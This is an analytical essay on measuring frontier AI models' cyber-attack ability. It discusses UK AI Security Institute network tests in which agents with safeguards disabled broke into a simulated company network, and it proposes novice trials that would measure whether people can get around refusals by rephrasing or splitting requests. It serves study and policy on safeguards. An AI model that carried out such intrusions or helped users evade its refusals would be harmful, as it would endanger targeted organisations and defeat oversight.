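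The minimum improvement matters because computer attacks are easy to repeat. If a tool raised novices' success rate from 1% to 3%, the gain would be far below a 10-point minimum, but it would add 20,000 successful attacks over a million attempts.

Other parts of the method wouldn't transfer at all. Gupta and colleagues also measure how often a model gives technical instructions and how expert those instructions are. An agent that carried out a whole attack without explaining anything to its user would score low on both.

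### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute has concentrated on what models can do alone. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In a 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same budget. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%. The models did far worse on a simulated industrial control system, where the latest ones completed an average of fewer than two of seven steps.

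In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that the designers deliberately left open.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

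The results are strong evidence about this network. A model that succeeded only 74% of the time would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But repeating the test on one network can't show how often the model would succeed on others. The network also had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring ability. As the institute points out, the results don't reflect how the public versions perform, because those have safeguards on.

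Zero Energy is most relevant to OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, which is that a model can carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets when given a broad goal. It gives outside support to a rating that OpenAI had made three months earlier. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may have used targets with different levels of protection. A threshold that refers to "hardened" targets needs to define the term precisely enough for outsiders to apply it.

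Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so the test couldn't show whether this weakness would have stopped the attack. Repeating it with defenders would help settle how dangerous the model is to organisations that watch their networks.

### What novices and forums can still add

If an agent can complete an attack alone, its user's hacking skill matters much less, so it would make little sense to delay a decision about OpenAI's Critical threshold until novices had tried the model. The NCSC didn't wait for evidence from criminals either. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

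Trials with novices are still useful for measuring how much help people can get from an AI despite its safeguards. Researchers could give one group the public version of an agent, another a version without cyber safeguards, and a third no AI. If novices did no better with the public version than without AI, and the trial was large enough, the safeguards would probably be effective against people like them. If they did nearly as well as the group using the version without safeguards, the developer would have a serious problem. A test of the agent alone can't show this, because it doesn't include a person rephrasing requests or splitting up a project to get around a refusal.

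Such a trial could also show how much of an agent's ability novices fail to use. This matters when estimating harm, but it is little reassurance, since later agents may need less direction.

Forum data can show whether offenders have got hold of comparable agents without safeguards, and what they do with them. If an agent can break into a company for $50 but the price of stolen access doesn't fall, offenders may not have the agent, may be unable to make money from more break-ins, or may face better defences. Tests on a simulated network can't show which of these explanations is right.

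### Who has to prove what

Developers have to act before they can be sure whether a model is dangerous, so the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. People who favour precaution want the developer to show that a model is safe, while their opponents want evidence of danger before anyone restricts a useful tool.

OpenAI has moved towards precaution. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and it strengthened its safeguards for Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical ability. The main argument for this approach is that by the time investigators have confirmed that novices are using a model to attack hospitals, for example, the attacks have happened, and someone may have released a similar model that nobody can withdraw.

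The case against restrictions is stronger in cybersecurity than in weapons research, because attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities. A company looking for flaws in its own software may make the same requests as a criminal looking for a way in. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes officials exploring how the strongest models could help defend public services. Large organisations such as governments can apply for special access. A small business with no security staff may be less able to apply, although it has more to gain from the help.

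Test results used to justify a restriction may also not hold in real attacks, much as the results of the computer-based biology trial didn't hold in the laboratory. If another developer offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a restriction may inconvenience defenders while criminals switch to that model. Google allows for this by considering the models already available to the public. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

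Each side is right about some cases. A restriction is worth its cost when:

Probability that the model is dangerous × harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the restriction

Suppose a restriction would cost legitimate users $20 million, and a dangerous model would cause $400 million in damage. If the restriction prevented all of the damage, it would be worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 5%. If the restriction prevented only a quarter of the damage because most criminals could switch to another model, that probability would have to exceed 20%. Both thresholds are far below certainty, so a developer that waited for conclusive evidence would wait too long. But restrictions that criminals can easily avoid need stronger evidence that the model is dangerous.

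I think the burden of proof should depend on how hard the decision is to reverse. Being unable to rule out harm is enough reason to delay a release for a few weeks or to limit the most dangerous functions to trusted users. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so a developer should first have tests whose upper estimates of harm are acceptable. Permanently restricting defenders also requires more evidence than one alarming benchmark.

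Developers that restrict a model as a precaution should state what evidence would lead them to loosen the restriction. For Astra, that evidence could be a trial showing that novices gain little from a less restricted version, together with repeated network tests in which defenders stop the model. Without such a commitment, a temporary restriction could last indefinitely, because developers could treat a low rate of misuse as a reason to keep it and a high rate as a reason to tighten it.
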